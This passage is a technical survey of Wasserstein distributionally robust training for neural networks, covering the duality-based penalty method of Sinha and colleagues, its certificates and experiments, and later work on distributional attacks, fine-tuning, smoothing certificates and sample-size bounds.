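Suppose the loss is $\ell(z) = z^2/2$, the transport cost is $c(z,z_0) = (z-z_0)^2$, the only data point is $z_0 = 1$, and $\gamma = 1$. The adversary maximizes $z^2/2 - (z-1)^2$. The derivative, $z - 2(z-1)$, is zero at $z = 2$, where the loss is 2 and the transport cost is 1. The surrogate is therefore $\phi_1 = 2 - 1 = 1$.

The adversary's average transport cost is 1, which Sinha and colleagues call the achieved level of robustness, $\hat\rho$. At this radius the upper bound is $\gamma\hat\rho + \phi_1 = 2$. The bound is exact, because the adversary can put all the probability at 2, which gives a loss of 2.

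The same $\gamma$ also gives a bound of $\rho + 1$ at every other radius $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.25$ the bound is 1.25, while the true worst case moves the point by 0.5, to 1.5, for a loss of 1.125. At $\rho = 4$ the bound is 5, while the true worst-case loss is 4.5.

Plotted against $\rho$, the true worst-case loss is the concave curve $(1+\sqrt{\rho})^2/2$, and the bound is the straight line that touches it at $\rho = 1$. In general, the duality formula gives a line with slope $\gamma$ for each $\gamma$, and the worst-case loss at each radius is the lowest of these lines, so no line passes below the curve. The bound is exact at $\rho = 0.25$ when $\gamma = 1.5$. The adversary then stops at 1.5, and the bound is $0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125$.

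Once a model is trained, finding the best $\gamma$ for a given radius is a search over one number. Choosing $\gamma$ before training is harder, because the distance the adversary moves for a given $\gamma$ depends on the model. This is the practical difficulty behind Staib and Jegelka's complaint that no formula converts a desired $\epsilon$ into a penalty.

A small penalty coefficient $\gamma$ can also make the bound useless. In this example, when $\gamma \le 0.5$, the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty, so the adversary gains without limit by moving farther, and the surrogate is infinite.

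### Smooth losses and large penalties

Gradient ascent is guaranteed to find a function's maximum only if there are no lesser peaks where it can get stuck. A neural network's loss, as a function of its input, usually has many. Subtracting $\gamma c$ curves the function downwards, and a large enough $\gamma$ leaves a single peak.

Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ changes by at most $L_{zz}\|z-z'\|$ between any two points $z$ and $z'$. The loss then has a curvature of at most $L_{zz}$ in any direction. If the cost has a curvature of at least 1 in every direction, $\ell - \gamma c$ has a curvature of at most $L_{zz} - \gamma$. When $\gamma > L_{zz}$, this bound is negative, so the function is strongly concave and the error of gradient ascent shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The squared distance has a curvature of 2, so $\gamma > L_{zz}/2$ is enough for that cost.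 This matches the threshold of 0.5 in the example above, where $L_{zz} = 1$.

Strong concavity also lets us bound the error of an unfinished search. If the curvature is at most $-\lambda$ and the gradient at the current point has length $g$, the maximum is at most $g^2/(2\lambda)$ higher than the current value. Adding this amount to the current value gives a valid upper bound on the maximum.

Networks with ReLU activations, which compute $\max(0,u)$, have no finite $L_{zz}$ because the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $u = 0$. Suppose the loss is $\ell(z) = \max(0,z)$ with squared-distance cost, a data point at $z_0 = -0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$. The slope at the data point is zero, and a small movement in either direction only adds transport cost, but moving to 0.4 raises the loss by 0.4 at a cost of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.15. Gradient ascent from the data point, as in Sinha and colleagues' algorithm,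 stays there and returns a surrogate of 0. The supposed bound at $\rho = 0.25$ would then be 0.25, although the true worst-case loss is 0.4. This problem affects data points between $-1/(4\gamma)$ and 0, a range that narrows as $\gamma$ grows but never disappears.

Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). It equals $u$ for positive $u$ and $e^u - 1$ for negative $u$, so its slope changes without a jump. They support the recommendation with their hardness proof for ReLU networks, which builds on work by Katz and colleagues, who encoded logical satisfiability problems in a network's weights. The proof shows that the problem is hard for some weights, but not how hard it is for trained networks. The problem can also be hard for smooth networks, because their penalized loss can have many peaks when $\gamma$ is low.

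### The training loop

Each training step handles an example $(x,y)$ as follows:

1. Start at $\hat{x} = x$ and take several gradient ascent steps on $\ell(\theta;(\hat{x},y)) - \gamma\|\hat{x}-x\|_2^2$. The experiments use 15.
2. Update the parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;(\hat{x},y))$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, treating $\hat{x}$ as fixed.

This method is close to the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but it penalizes the size of the perturbation instead of setting a hard limit on it. A simple implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training.

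The second step ignores the worst perturbation's dependence on $\theta$. This doesn't matter at the exact peak, because the derivative with respect to $\hat{x}$ is zero there, so a small shift of the peak has no first-order effect on the surrogate. The gradient of the surrogate is therefore the gradient of the loss at the perturbed example. Strong concavity also ensures that a change of size $r$ in $\theta$ moves the peak by at most $rL_{z\theta}/(\gamma - L_{zz})$, where $L_{z\theta}$ bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the parameters.

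Sinha and colleagues use these facts to prove that training converges. Over $T$ steps, the average squared gradient of the robust objective falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, down to a floor set by the error of the inner search. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has the same rate on smooth non-convex problems. In both cases, training is guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is small, which may not be the best model. The constants worsen as $\gamma$ decreases towards $L_{zz}$.

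Sinha and colleagues later restated this theorem in an extended version of the paper, with Riccardo Volpi as an additional author. The rate is unchanged, but the constant in front of the main term rises from about 2.8 to 4, the floor doubles, and the theorem now requires a minimum number of steps. The extended version also adds concrete bounds on the smoothness of neural networks, which a developer needs in order to know whether a given $\gamma$ is large enough.

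### From the training sample to the population

The triangle argument of Staib and Jegelka carried robustness over to new data only if the training sample was close to the population in Wasserstein distance, which in high dimension takes an impossible amount of data. Sinha and colleagues avoid the requirement by applying duality to the population itself:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] \le \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)].$$

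The only unknown on the right-hand side is the population average of the surrogate. For a fixed model, the surrogate is a single bounded function, so we can estimate its average from $n$ samples with an error that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, regardless of how many pixels the images have. This estimate doesn't depend on the distance between the sample and the population, so it doesn't matter that this distance is usually infinite when changing a label has infinite transport cost.

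Training chooses $\theta$ after seeing the data, so the estimate has to be accurate for all parameters at once. Theorem 3 of the paper assumes that the loss never exceeds $M_\ell$ in absolute value. Then, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, every $\theta$ and every $\rho \ge 0$ satisfy

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)] \le \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\epsilon_n(t),$$

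with the statistical error term

$$\epsilon_n(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big(b_2M_\ell\sqrt{t} + b_1\gamma\sqrt{M_\ell}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(\mathcal{F},uM_\ell)}\,du\Big).$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are numerical constants, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of loss functions $\ell(\theta;\cdot)$ as $\theta$ varies. The covering number $N(\mathcal{F},r)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every member of $\mathcal{F}$ differs from one of them by at most $r$ at every $z$, and it measures how rich $\mathcal{F}$ is.

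The theorem is worded to cover all $\gamma$ simultaneously, but the printed proof handles one $\gamma$ at a time. The difference matters to a developer who picks $\gamma$ after looking at the data. If the developer picks from $m$ values chosen in advance, replacing $t$ by $t + \log m$ is enough.

Without the error term, the right side is the line from the one-dimensional example, averaged over the training set. It is again exact for the training distribution at one radius, which is the average cost of the adversary's movements:

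$$\hat\rho_n(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}_n}[c(T_\gamma(\theta;Z),Z)], \qquad T_\gamma(\theta;z_0) = \arg\max_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)\}.$$

At $\rho = \hat\rho_n(\theta)$, the worst-case loss around the population therefore exceeds the worst-case loss around the training sample by at most $\epsilon_n(t)$.

For neural networks, $\epsilon_n(t)$ is large. If the model has $d$ parameters and the loss is Lipschitz in them, the leading error term is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$. With a million parameters and 60,000 training images, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 4, before multiplying by the other factors. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be too large for security-critical use. The theorem is best read as proof that robustness generalizes given enough data, at a rate that doesn't worsen as the input dimension grows.

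Theorem 4 concerns the distance the adversary moves. It requires $\gamma > L_{zz}$. Suppose every example has norm at most $M_z$, and the cost changes by at most $L_c$ per unit of distance. Write $\Theta$ for the set of permitted parameters and $N(\Theta,r)$ for the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover it. The proof shows that for any $s > 0$,

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\big|\hat\rho_n(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[c(T_\gamma(\theta;Z),Z)]\big|\ge s\Big)\le 2N\Big(\Theta,\tfrac{(\gamma-L_{zz})s}{4L_cL_{z\theta}}\Big)\exp\Big(-\tfrac{ns^2}{32L_c^2M_z^2}\Big).$$

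With enough data, an adversary with penalty $\gamma$ moves new examples about as far on average as it moves training examples, whatever the parameters. The error again shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{d/n}$. The proof covers $\Theta$ with a fine grid, applies a standard concentration inequality at each grid point, and extends the result to the points in between using the fact that the peak moves smoothly. As $\gamma$ approaches $L_{zz}$, the peak can move faster, so the grid has to be finer and the bound weakens. A variant of the theorem replaces the condition on the transport cost with the assumption that the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate.

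The "achieved level of robustness" $\hat\rho_n$ is the radius at which the bound is exact, and the value of the bound indicates how well the model withstands perturbation. A larger $\hat\rho_n$ does not imply a more robust model. At a fixed transport penalty, the adversary moves less when the model is more stable, because there is less to gain. For example, a model that ignores its input has $\hat\rho_n = 0$, even though no perturbation can harm it.

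### Certificates from test data

Duality holds for any distribution, including the empirical distribution $\hat{P}_{\text{test}}$ of a test set with $n_{\text{test}}$ examples $Z_i$. Let $R(\rho)$ be the worst-case expected loss over all distributions within transport cost $\rho$ of $\hat{P}_{\text{test}}$. For all $\gamma, \rho \ge 0$,

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_i\;\sup_{z:\,c(z,Z_i)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;z) \;\le\; R(\rho) \;\le\; \gamma\rho+\frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_i\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_i).$$

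The left side is the loss under a pointwise adversary, and the middle term is the loss over the ball. Proposition 3.1 of Staib and Jegelka compares the two. The right side is the most usable certificate in the paper because it can be computed when $\gamma$ is large enough and involves no covering numbers or unspecified constants.

The bound applies only to perturbations of the test examples used to compute it. It extends easily to the population if the developer fixes $\theta$ and $\gamma$ before looking at the test set, because there is then only one function to average. With 10,000 test examples and a loss between 0 and $M$, Hoeffding's inequality adds $0.015M$ to the bound at 99% confidence. However, $M$ can be large, because the usual training loss for classifiers can be very high on a confidently misclassified input.

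That loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. A misclassified input has a loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because the correct label then has probability at most one half. A certificate of 0.1 on the average loss therefore limits the error rate to about 14% under every distribution in the ball. It gives no assurance about any particular image, because the adversary can concentrate its movement on the most vulnerable images while the average loss stays low.

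Each term of the average also gives a guarantee for a single test image. By the definition of the surrogate, the loss is at most $\gamma\rho + \phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_0,y_0))$ for every input within cost $\rho$ of a test image $x_0$ with label $y_0$. If this bound is below $\ln 2$, no permitted perturbation makes the model misclassify that image.

All these bounds require the global maximum in the definition of $\phi_\gamma$. If the search stops at a lower local maximum, the computed surrogate is too low, and the resulting bound may fall below the true worst-case loss, as in the ReLU example.

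### The experiments

For their first test, Sinha and colleagues drew points in the plane from a normal distribution and labelled them by whether they lay inside or outside a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$. They removed the points near the circle to leave a wide gap between the classes. They then trained small networks, with hidden layers of four and two units, using ERM, one-step adversarial training and the penalty method with $\gamma = 2$.

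About 70% of the remaining points were in the inner class, so a robust boundary should lie towards the outer edge of the gap, where inner points have to move farther to cross it. The penalty method pushed the boundary farther out than the other methods did. Its boundary was nearly circular with ELU activations but lopsided with ReLU activations, for which there is no guarantee at $\gamma = 2$. ERM and one-step adversarial training gave lopsided boundaries with either activation.

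The paper plots the certificate for this network against an estimate of its worst-case loss on test data. The two nearly coincide around $\hat\rho_n$, and the certificate stays above the estimate elsewhere. However, the plotted certificate omits $\epsilon_n(t)$, so it is not the population bound that Theorem 3 proves. The close match suggests that the theorem's error term is very pessimistic here. The test curve may also be too low at large radii, because those points come from low penalties, where gradient ascent may miss the worst perturbation.

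On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a convolutional network with ELU activations. The average Euclidean norm of an image is 9.21, and they set $\gamma$ to 0.04 times that, so $\gamma \approx 0.37$. ERM, the penalty method and three kinds of adversarial training all reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. Under iterated attacks that limited either the Euclidean length of the perturbation or the change to each pixel, the penalty method made the fewest errors, and ERM made the most.

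The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, the search may have returned too low a value. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, this could lower the average surrogate by up to $0.02M$. The check is also approximate, because it measures the curvature of the loss only at the training images, and the curvature may be greater at the points the adversary can reach. The MNIST certificate, which again omits $\epsilon_n(t)$, is therefore a good estimate rather than a proof.

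Sinha and colleagues also measured how far an adversary moved the test images under a fixed transport penalty. The distance differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was smallest for the penalty method, which indicates that its loss has small gradients around real images. When they lowered the penalty until a network misclassified a digit, the altered image for the penalty method tended to resemble the predicted digit, judging by eye from a handful of images.

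Their last experiment applied the idea to reinforcement learning in the cart-pole task, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it for at most 400 steps. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected future reward for each action in each state. In the robust version, each simulated step ends in a nearby state with a lower reward, chosen by minimizing the reward plus $\gamma$ times the cost of the displacement.

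After training, Sinha and colleagues tested both agents in environments with altered physics. Both lasted essentially all 400 steps in the original environment and in three easier ones. With a pole twice as heavy, the ordinary agent lasted 150 steps on average and the robust agent 334. With a pole half as long, the averages were 245 and 400, and with gravity five times as strong they were 190 and 399. No certificate covers these changes, so the results are only empirical evidence that training against small perturbations can help with larger, more systematic ones. Sinha and colleagues did not test another robust method because they saw no clear way to choose a matching perturbation size for one.

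### Large attacks

The appendix reports results outside the range of the guarantees. With $\gamma$ halved on MNIST, to 0.02 times the average norm, the inner problem was not strongly concave for more than 10% of the training images, and the differences between the adversarial methods became less clear. Sinha and colleagues state that their method is then a heuristic like the others. Lowering $\gamma$ further brought diminishing gains in robustness against a fixed adversary.

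They then compared the penalty method, still with its Euclidean cost, to adversarial training that limits the largest change to any pixel. The methods performed about equally well when trained with small perturbations. When trained with large ones, the penalty method was more accurate on unaltered images and under imperceptible attacks, but less accurate under large attacks, especially those with a per-pixel limit.

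Changing the cost to the square of the largest pixel change doesn't easily fix this. That cost has no curvature in most directions, so a large penalty no longer guarantees a single peak. Plain gradient steps also work poorly, because the penalty limits only the pixels that have changed the most. Sinha and colleagues devised a procedure that takes a gradient step on the loss and then reduces every pixel change above a certain level to that level, which it finds by sorting the changes. The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. The results followed the same pattern as with the Euclidean cost.

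### Opposite rankings on MNIST

In Sinha and colleagues' main comparison, the penalty method withstood attacks best. In Staib and Jegelka's, iterated adversarial training did best and the penalty method lagged behind. Both used convolutional networks with the same filter sizes and 15 steps for iterated attacks, but other settings differed:

| | Sinha and colleagues | Staib and Jegelka |
|---|---|---|
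| Penalty $\gamma$ | about 0.37 | 0.001 |
| Activation in the penalty method | ELU | ELU |
| Activation in adversarial training | ELU | ReLU |
| Limit on perturbations in adversarial training | Euclidean length | change to each pixel |
| Size of that limit | matched to $\sqrt{\hat\rho_n}$ of the penalty method | 0.1 |

The difference in $\gamma$ is probably the most important one. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the squared distance between two MNIST images is at most 784. If both papers scale the loss and the transport cost in the same way, then at $\gamma = 0.001$ the penalty for replacing an image with any other is at most 0.784. A confident misclassification can raise the loss by several times that amount, so the penalty barely limits the adversary, and the perturbations stay small mostly because the search stops after 15 steps. At $\gamma = 0.37$, an adversary that raises the loss by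 1 can move an image by at most about 1.6, roughly a sixth of the average image norm.

Staib and Jegelka chose 0.001 because it performed best among the nine values they tried between 0.0001 and 1, which included 0.3. Their attacks changed each pixel by up to 0.2. Even a change of 0.1 to every pixel has a Euclidean length of 2.8, well beyond the changes that training with a penalty of 0.37 prepares a network for. Against attacks of that size, the penalty method did best with a penalty too small for its guarantee to hold, and it still performed worse than iterated adversarial training. The appendix to Sinha and colleagues' paper reports similar results for large attacks.

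The choice of competing methods may have favoured the penalty method in the original comparison. Sinha and colleagues set the perturbation size for adversarial training to the root-mean-square distance that the penalty method's adversary moved the data. By Proposition 3.1, a pointwise adversary with that limit is no stronger than one that can divide the same budget unevenly across images, so the competing methods trained against a weaker adversary. In Staib and Jegelka's main test, the mismatch of norms favoured the competing methods instead, although those methods also did better under a Euclidean attack.

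The two results are compatible if the penalty method works better against very small perturbations and iterated adversarial training works better against larger ones. Neither paper settles this, because neither compares the methods using the same activation and optimizer while tuning each method separately for every attack size.

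## How far Wasserstein guarantees for neural networks have been carried since

The guarantees of Sinha and colleagues cover only small perturbations. RobustBench provides a standard for comparison because each of its leaderboards fixes the size of the attack. On one CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255. On another, the attacker can make any change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the limit is 4/255 per colour value.

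Bunzel reports a top score of 75.28% among the 98 models at 8/255. The scores come from AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. Attacks can miss damaging perturbations, so each score is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation, whereas a certificate guarantees a lower bound.

Since 2017, researchers have made more progress on attacks and defences for Wasserstein balls than on certificates that hold at these sizes.

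### Adversarial training with a learned penalty

The original adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues trains on the perturbation with the highest loss. One variant, TRADES, searches for the perturbation that changes the network's output most and adds a multiple of that change to the ordinary loss on the original image. Another, MART, puts more weight on images where the network gives the correct label a low probability. The TRADES and MART losses depend on the original image as well as the perturbed one, so they don't fit the formulation of Sinha and colleagues.

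Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, solved this by duplicating the image. Each example becomes $(x, x, y)$. The adversary can move the first copy at the usual cost $c$, but moving the second copy or changing the label costs $\infty$. The loss $g_\theta(x',x,y)$ can then compare the two copies, and the dual problem is

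$$\inf_{\theta,\,\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\epsilon+\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\{g_\theta(x',x,y)-\gamma c(x',x)\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

If every move longer than $\epsilon$ also costs $\infty$, this problem reduces to the ordinary pointwise version of each method. Every permitted move then costs at most $\epsilon$, so the average cost does too, and the shared budget never restricts the adversary.

For training, Bui and colleagues replace the infinite cost outside the ball with a steep but finite one, so a perturbation can go slightly outside the ball if the gain in loss is large. They also learn the penalty $\gamma$, raising it after each batch if the average cost was above $\epsilon$ and lowering it if the average was below. This removes the need to guess which penalty corresponds to a desired radius, a problem both 2017 papers left open.

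The gains against strong attacks were consistent but small. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 52.12% to 52.98% for the method of Mądry and colleagues and from 53.82% to 54.45% for TRADES. Some of the gain could have come from training on larger perturbations, since the average largest pixel change grew from 0.031 to 0.034. To check this, Bui and colleagues trained a smaller network with a hard limit of 0.034. Its accuracy, averaged over six attack strengths, rose by 0.75 percentage points, compared with 3.08 points for the learned penalty.

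The gains were much larger on MNIST. When networks trained for perturbations of 0.3 were attacked with perturbations of 0.4, accuracy was 0.6% with ordinary TRADES and 94.5% with the new version. However, these figures come from only one gradient attack. At 0.3, AutoAttack lowered the new version's accuracy from 96.9% to 92.2%, so a stronger attack might also find more errors at 0.4.

Bui and colleagues tried the method of Sinha and colleagues and did not get reasonable performance from it. Their own method provides no certificate, because nothing keeps the learned $\gamma$ high enough to guarantee that gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation.

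### Sensitivity and stronger attacks

Staib and Jegelka tested their networks only against pointwise attacks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, built an attack that uses the whole Wasserstein ball. They start from the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the ball grows from radius zero. For $p > 1$ and a loss that changes at a limited rate,

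$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\epsilon\Upsilon+o(\epsilon),\qquad \Upsilon=\big(\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^q\big)^{1/q},$$

where $1/p+1/q=1$ and $o(\epsilon)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. If the adversary's limit is on the change to each pixel, $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

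The theorem also gives an attack that achieves this rate, in which an image whose gradient has size $g$ moves a distance $\epsilon(g/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$. With $p=2$, the distance is proportional to the gradient, which is how Staib and Jegelka's fast variant divides its budget. Their linear approximation therefore gives the right division for small radii. Bai and colleagues repeat the step many times and project the perturbed dataset back into the ball whenever it leaves.

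Leading RobustBench networks averaged 57.66% accuracy under pointwise AutoAttack at 8/255. When the attacker could divide the same budget unevenly across images, with $p=2$, the average fell to 45.46%. For Euclidean perturbations of 0.5, the same change in the attack lowered the average from 75.78% to 61.69%.

The attack worked only with a suitable loss. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, accuracy at 8/255 was 61.32%, higher than under the pointwise attack, although by Proposition 3.1 the best distributional attack is at least as damaging as the pointwise one. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image crosses the decision boundary, so the attack wasted budget on images the network already misclassified. Bai and colleagues switched to a loss that is constant for misclassified images, which leaves more budget for the rest.

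This attack moves each image as a whole, whereas a Wasserstein adversary may split an image's probability among several inputs. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) first search for nearby misclassified inputs, then work out how much probability to send to each. At $p=2$, their attack produced the lowest accuracy on every model they tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it ran faster than the attack of Bai and colleagues. The 45.46% above therefore probably overstates how robust those networks are.

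Bai and colleagues also used $\Upsilon$ to estimate accuracy under attack. Let $C$ and $W$ be the average losses on correctly and incorrectly classified images. An overall average loss of $V$ then corresponds to an accuracy of $(W-V)/(W-C)$. If $C$ and $W$ barely change, an attack that raises the overall loss from $V$ to $V+\epsilon\Upsilon$ leaves a fraction

$$\frac{W-V-\epsilon\Upsilon}{W-V}$$

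of the original accuracy. For 100 images and a common architecture, computing such bounds took 0.55 seconds, while AutoAttack took 401. Under further assumptions, the formula gives a lower bound up to an error of $o(\epsilon)$, and nobody knows how large that error is at a given radius. At 8/255, the estimate for some networks was higher than their measured accuracy under attack, so it cannot serve as a certificate at the standard size.

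### Fine-tuning existing networks

*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, turns the attack into a training method. They took five robust networks from RobustBench and trained each for up to 20 more epochs, using a version of TRADES whose adversary has a $W_2$ budget. Each batch receives a share of the budget proportional to its sensitivity. They estimated $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the training set, so the algorithm doesn't have to store a budget for every image.

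The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent, before and after fine-tuning. Both attacks have size 8/255.

| Original training data | Unaltered images | Pointwise attack | $W_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019 network) | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| CIFAR-10 only (2024 network) | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Additional photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
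| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Training against the distributional adversary improved robustness to it in every case, which Staib and Jegelka could not show in their experiments. Pointwise robustness improved only for the networks trained without extra data. Bai and colleagues attribute the losses in the other networks to fine-tuning on the original CIFAR-10 images alone.

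The improvements may be somewhat overstated, because the figures are the best of several configurations for each network and the test attack is a 20-step version of the method used in training. Retraining only the last layer made the 2019 network less robust to both attacks.

### Low loss and high error

Most of this work trains on cross-entropy, which is also the loss that the certificate of Sinha and colleagues bounds. Le and colleagues prove that worst-case cross-entropy can rank classifiers in nearly the opposite order from worst-case error. At every positive radius, a classifier that the adversary can fool on almost every image may have a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one it can never fool.

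A two-class example shows how this happens. Suppose no permitted perturbation changes the output of either of two networks. The first network gives the correct label a probability of 51% on every image, so it makes no errors and has an average loss of 0.673. The second gives the correct label a probability of 49% on 90% of the images and 99.9% on the rest. It misclassifies 90% of the images, but its average loss is lower, at 0.642.

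Le and colleagues also found that their attack ranked some pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in opposite orders under the two losses. They proved that a loss always preserves the ranking by error only if it is a positive multiple of the 0–1 loss plus a constant for each label. Losses of this form provide no useful gradient.

A very low cross-entropy certificate, such as the 0.1 in the earlier example, still gives a useful upper bound on the error rate, but a certificate of 0.673 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 97%.

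### Certificates from random noise

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) certify accuracy directly, without placing conditions on the network, by randomizing its input. Before classifying $x$, the model replaces it with a sample from a distribution $S(x)$, for instance $x$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\bar h(x,y)$ be the probability that the resulting prediction is correct.

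If two inputs are close, their noisy versions are hard to tell apart, so the network must do about equally well on both. In symbols,

$$|\bar h(x_1,y)-\bar h(x_2,y)|\le \mathrm{TV}(S(x_1),S(x_2))\le\psi(d(x_1,x_2)),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The function $\psi$ is increasing and concave. For Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance, $\psi(r)=\mathrm{erf}(r/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma))$.

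If a transport plan moves the test distribution to a shifted one by an average distance of at most $\epsilon$, without changing labels, then averaging the inequality over the plan shows that accuracy changes by at most the average of $\psi(d)$. Since $\psi$ is concave, that average is at most $\psi(\epsilon)$. The model's accuracy therefore drops by at most $\psi(\epsilon)$ under any distribution within $W_1$ distance $\epsilon$.

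The guarantee covers ReLU networks and requires no inner maximization. It requires only an estimate of the randomized model's accuracy on unshifted data, which Kumar and colleagues obtained from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds, at 99.9% confidence. Other smoothing methods certify a single prediction by classifying many noisy copies of one image. Kumar and colleagues' method needs one noisy copy per image, but it guarantees only the overall accuracy.

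For pixel perturbations, the certified radius is small unless the noise is very strong. With $\sigma=0.25$, a quarter of the brightness range, an average movement of 0.1 can reduce accuracy by up to 16 percentage points. At RobustBench's Euclidean limit of 0.5, the possible loss is 68 points, and doubling the noise to $\sigma=0.5$ reduces it only to 38. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, for which the possible loss with $\sigma=0.5$ is 92 points. No robust CIFAR-10 model is accurate enough for the bound to give a useful guarantee at that length. Stronger noise also makes images harder to classify.

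Kumar and colleagues certified much higher accuracy than an undefended network achieves under attack with the same average perturbation budget. That baseline is easy to beat, because undefended networks fail under very small perturbations.

The method works better for shifts with only a few parameters. A colour shift, for example, multiplies the red, green and blue channels by three factors and then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. Kumar and colleagues measure distance by the size of these three parameters and add noise to them rather than to thousands of pixels. A colour shift can therefore be small by this measure even when the Euclidean distance is huge. With a smoothing distribution that picks one colour channel at random, they certified 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size. This works because a single channel, once rescaled, looks the same however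 strongly the shift has multiplied it. The guarantee covers only colour shifts, because any other change to an image has infinite distance under this measure.

Other work uses the Wasserstein distance to compare two images, treating each image as a distribution of brightness over pixel positions and measuring how far an attack moves that brightness. Under this distance, shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a small change, even if many pixel values change a lot. Kumar and colleagues instead measure the distance between two populations of images, and a guarantee for one distance does not apply to the other.

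### Bounds from the growth of the loss

Another way to avoid the smoothness condition is to use a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most the loss can change per unit of distance. The worst-case loss over a $W_p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ is at most the average loss plus $L\epsilon$. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) points out that this bound is exact for linear models but often loose otherwise. ReLU and tanh activations both have a maximum slope of 1, so the bound doesn't distinguish them, although tanh levels off and ReLU does not.

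Chu replaces the straight line $L\epsilon$ with a curve. Each data point has a growth function, which gives the largest increase in loss within distance $t$ of that point. For $p=1$, the lowest concave curve above the maximum of these functions over the data bounds the increase in worst-case loss. For other finite $p$, the construction is the same with $t^p$ on the horizontal axis. The loss need not be continuous, so the bound also applies to the 0–1 loss.

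Suppose a network classifies every image correctly and every image is at least 0.2 from the nearest misclassified input. The worst-case error rate at $p=2$ is then at most $(\epsilon/0.2)^2$, or 25% at $\epsilon=0.1$. But because the bound takes a maximum over the data, a single image within 0.1 of a misclassified input raises it to 100% at $\epsilon=0.1$.

Computing the growth function exactly is as hard as finding the worst perturbation. For neural networks, Chu uses a looser quantity that can be calculated layer by layer, including for attention layers. In a regression experiment on real data, this quantity gave tighter bounds than the Lipschitz constant.

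### How much data the theory needs

All of these bounds start from a given dataset or population. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, ask how closely the DRO problem on a training sample matches the one on the population. Write $R_P(\theta)$ for the largest expected loss within transport cost $\rho$ of a distribution $P$. They prove that for every $s>0$,

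$$\Pr\Big(\inf_\theta R_{P_0}(\theta)-\inf_\theta R_{\hat P_n}(\theta)\ge 2D_n+s\Big)\le e^{-2ns^2/M^2},$$

and the same holds with the two terms swapped. Here $M$ is an upper bound on the loss, and $D_n$ measures the richness of the set of models and shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$.

The loss must lie between 0 and $M$, change by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the input, and belong to a class with finite covering numbers. Cross-entropy stays below $M$ only if the developer caps it. The gradient may be discontinuous, so ReLU networks are allowed. The radius $\rho$ can be any fixed positive number and does not appear in the bound. An earlier bound contained a factor $\rho^{-(p-1)}$, which becomes very large at the small radii of adversarial training.

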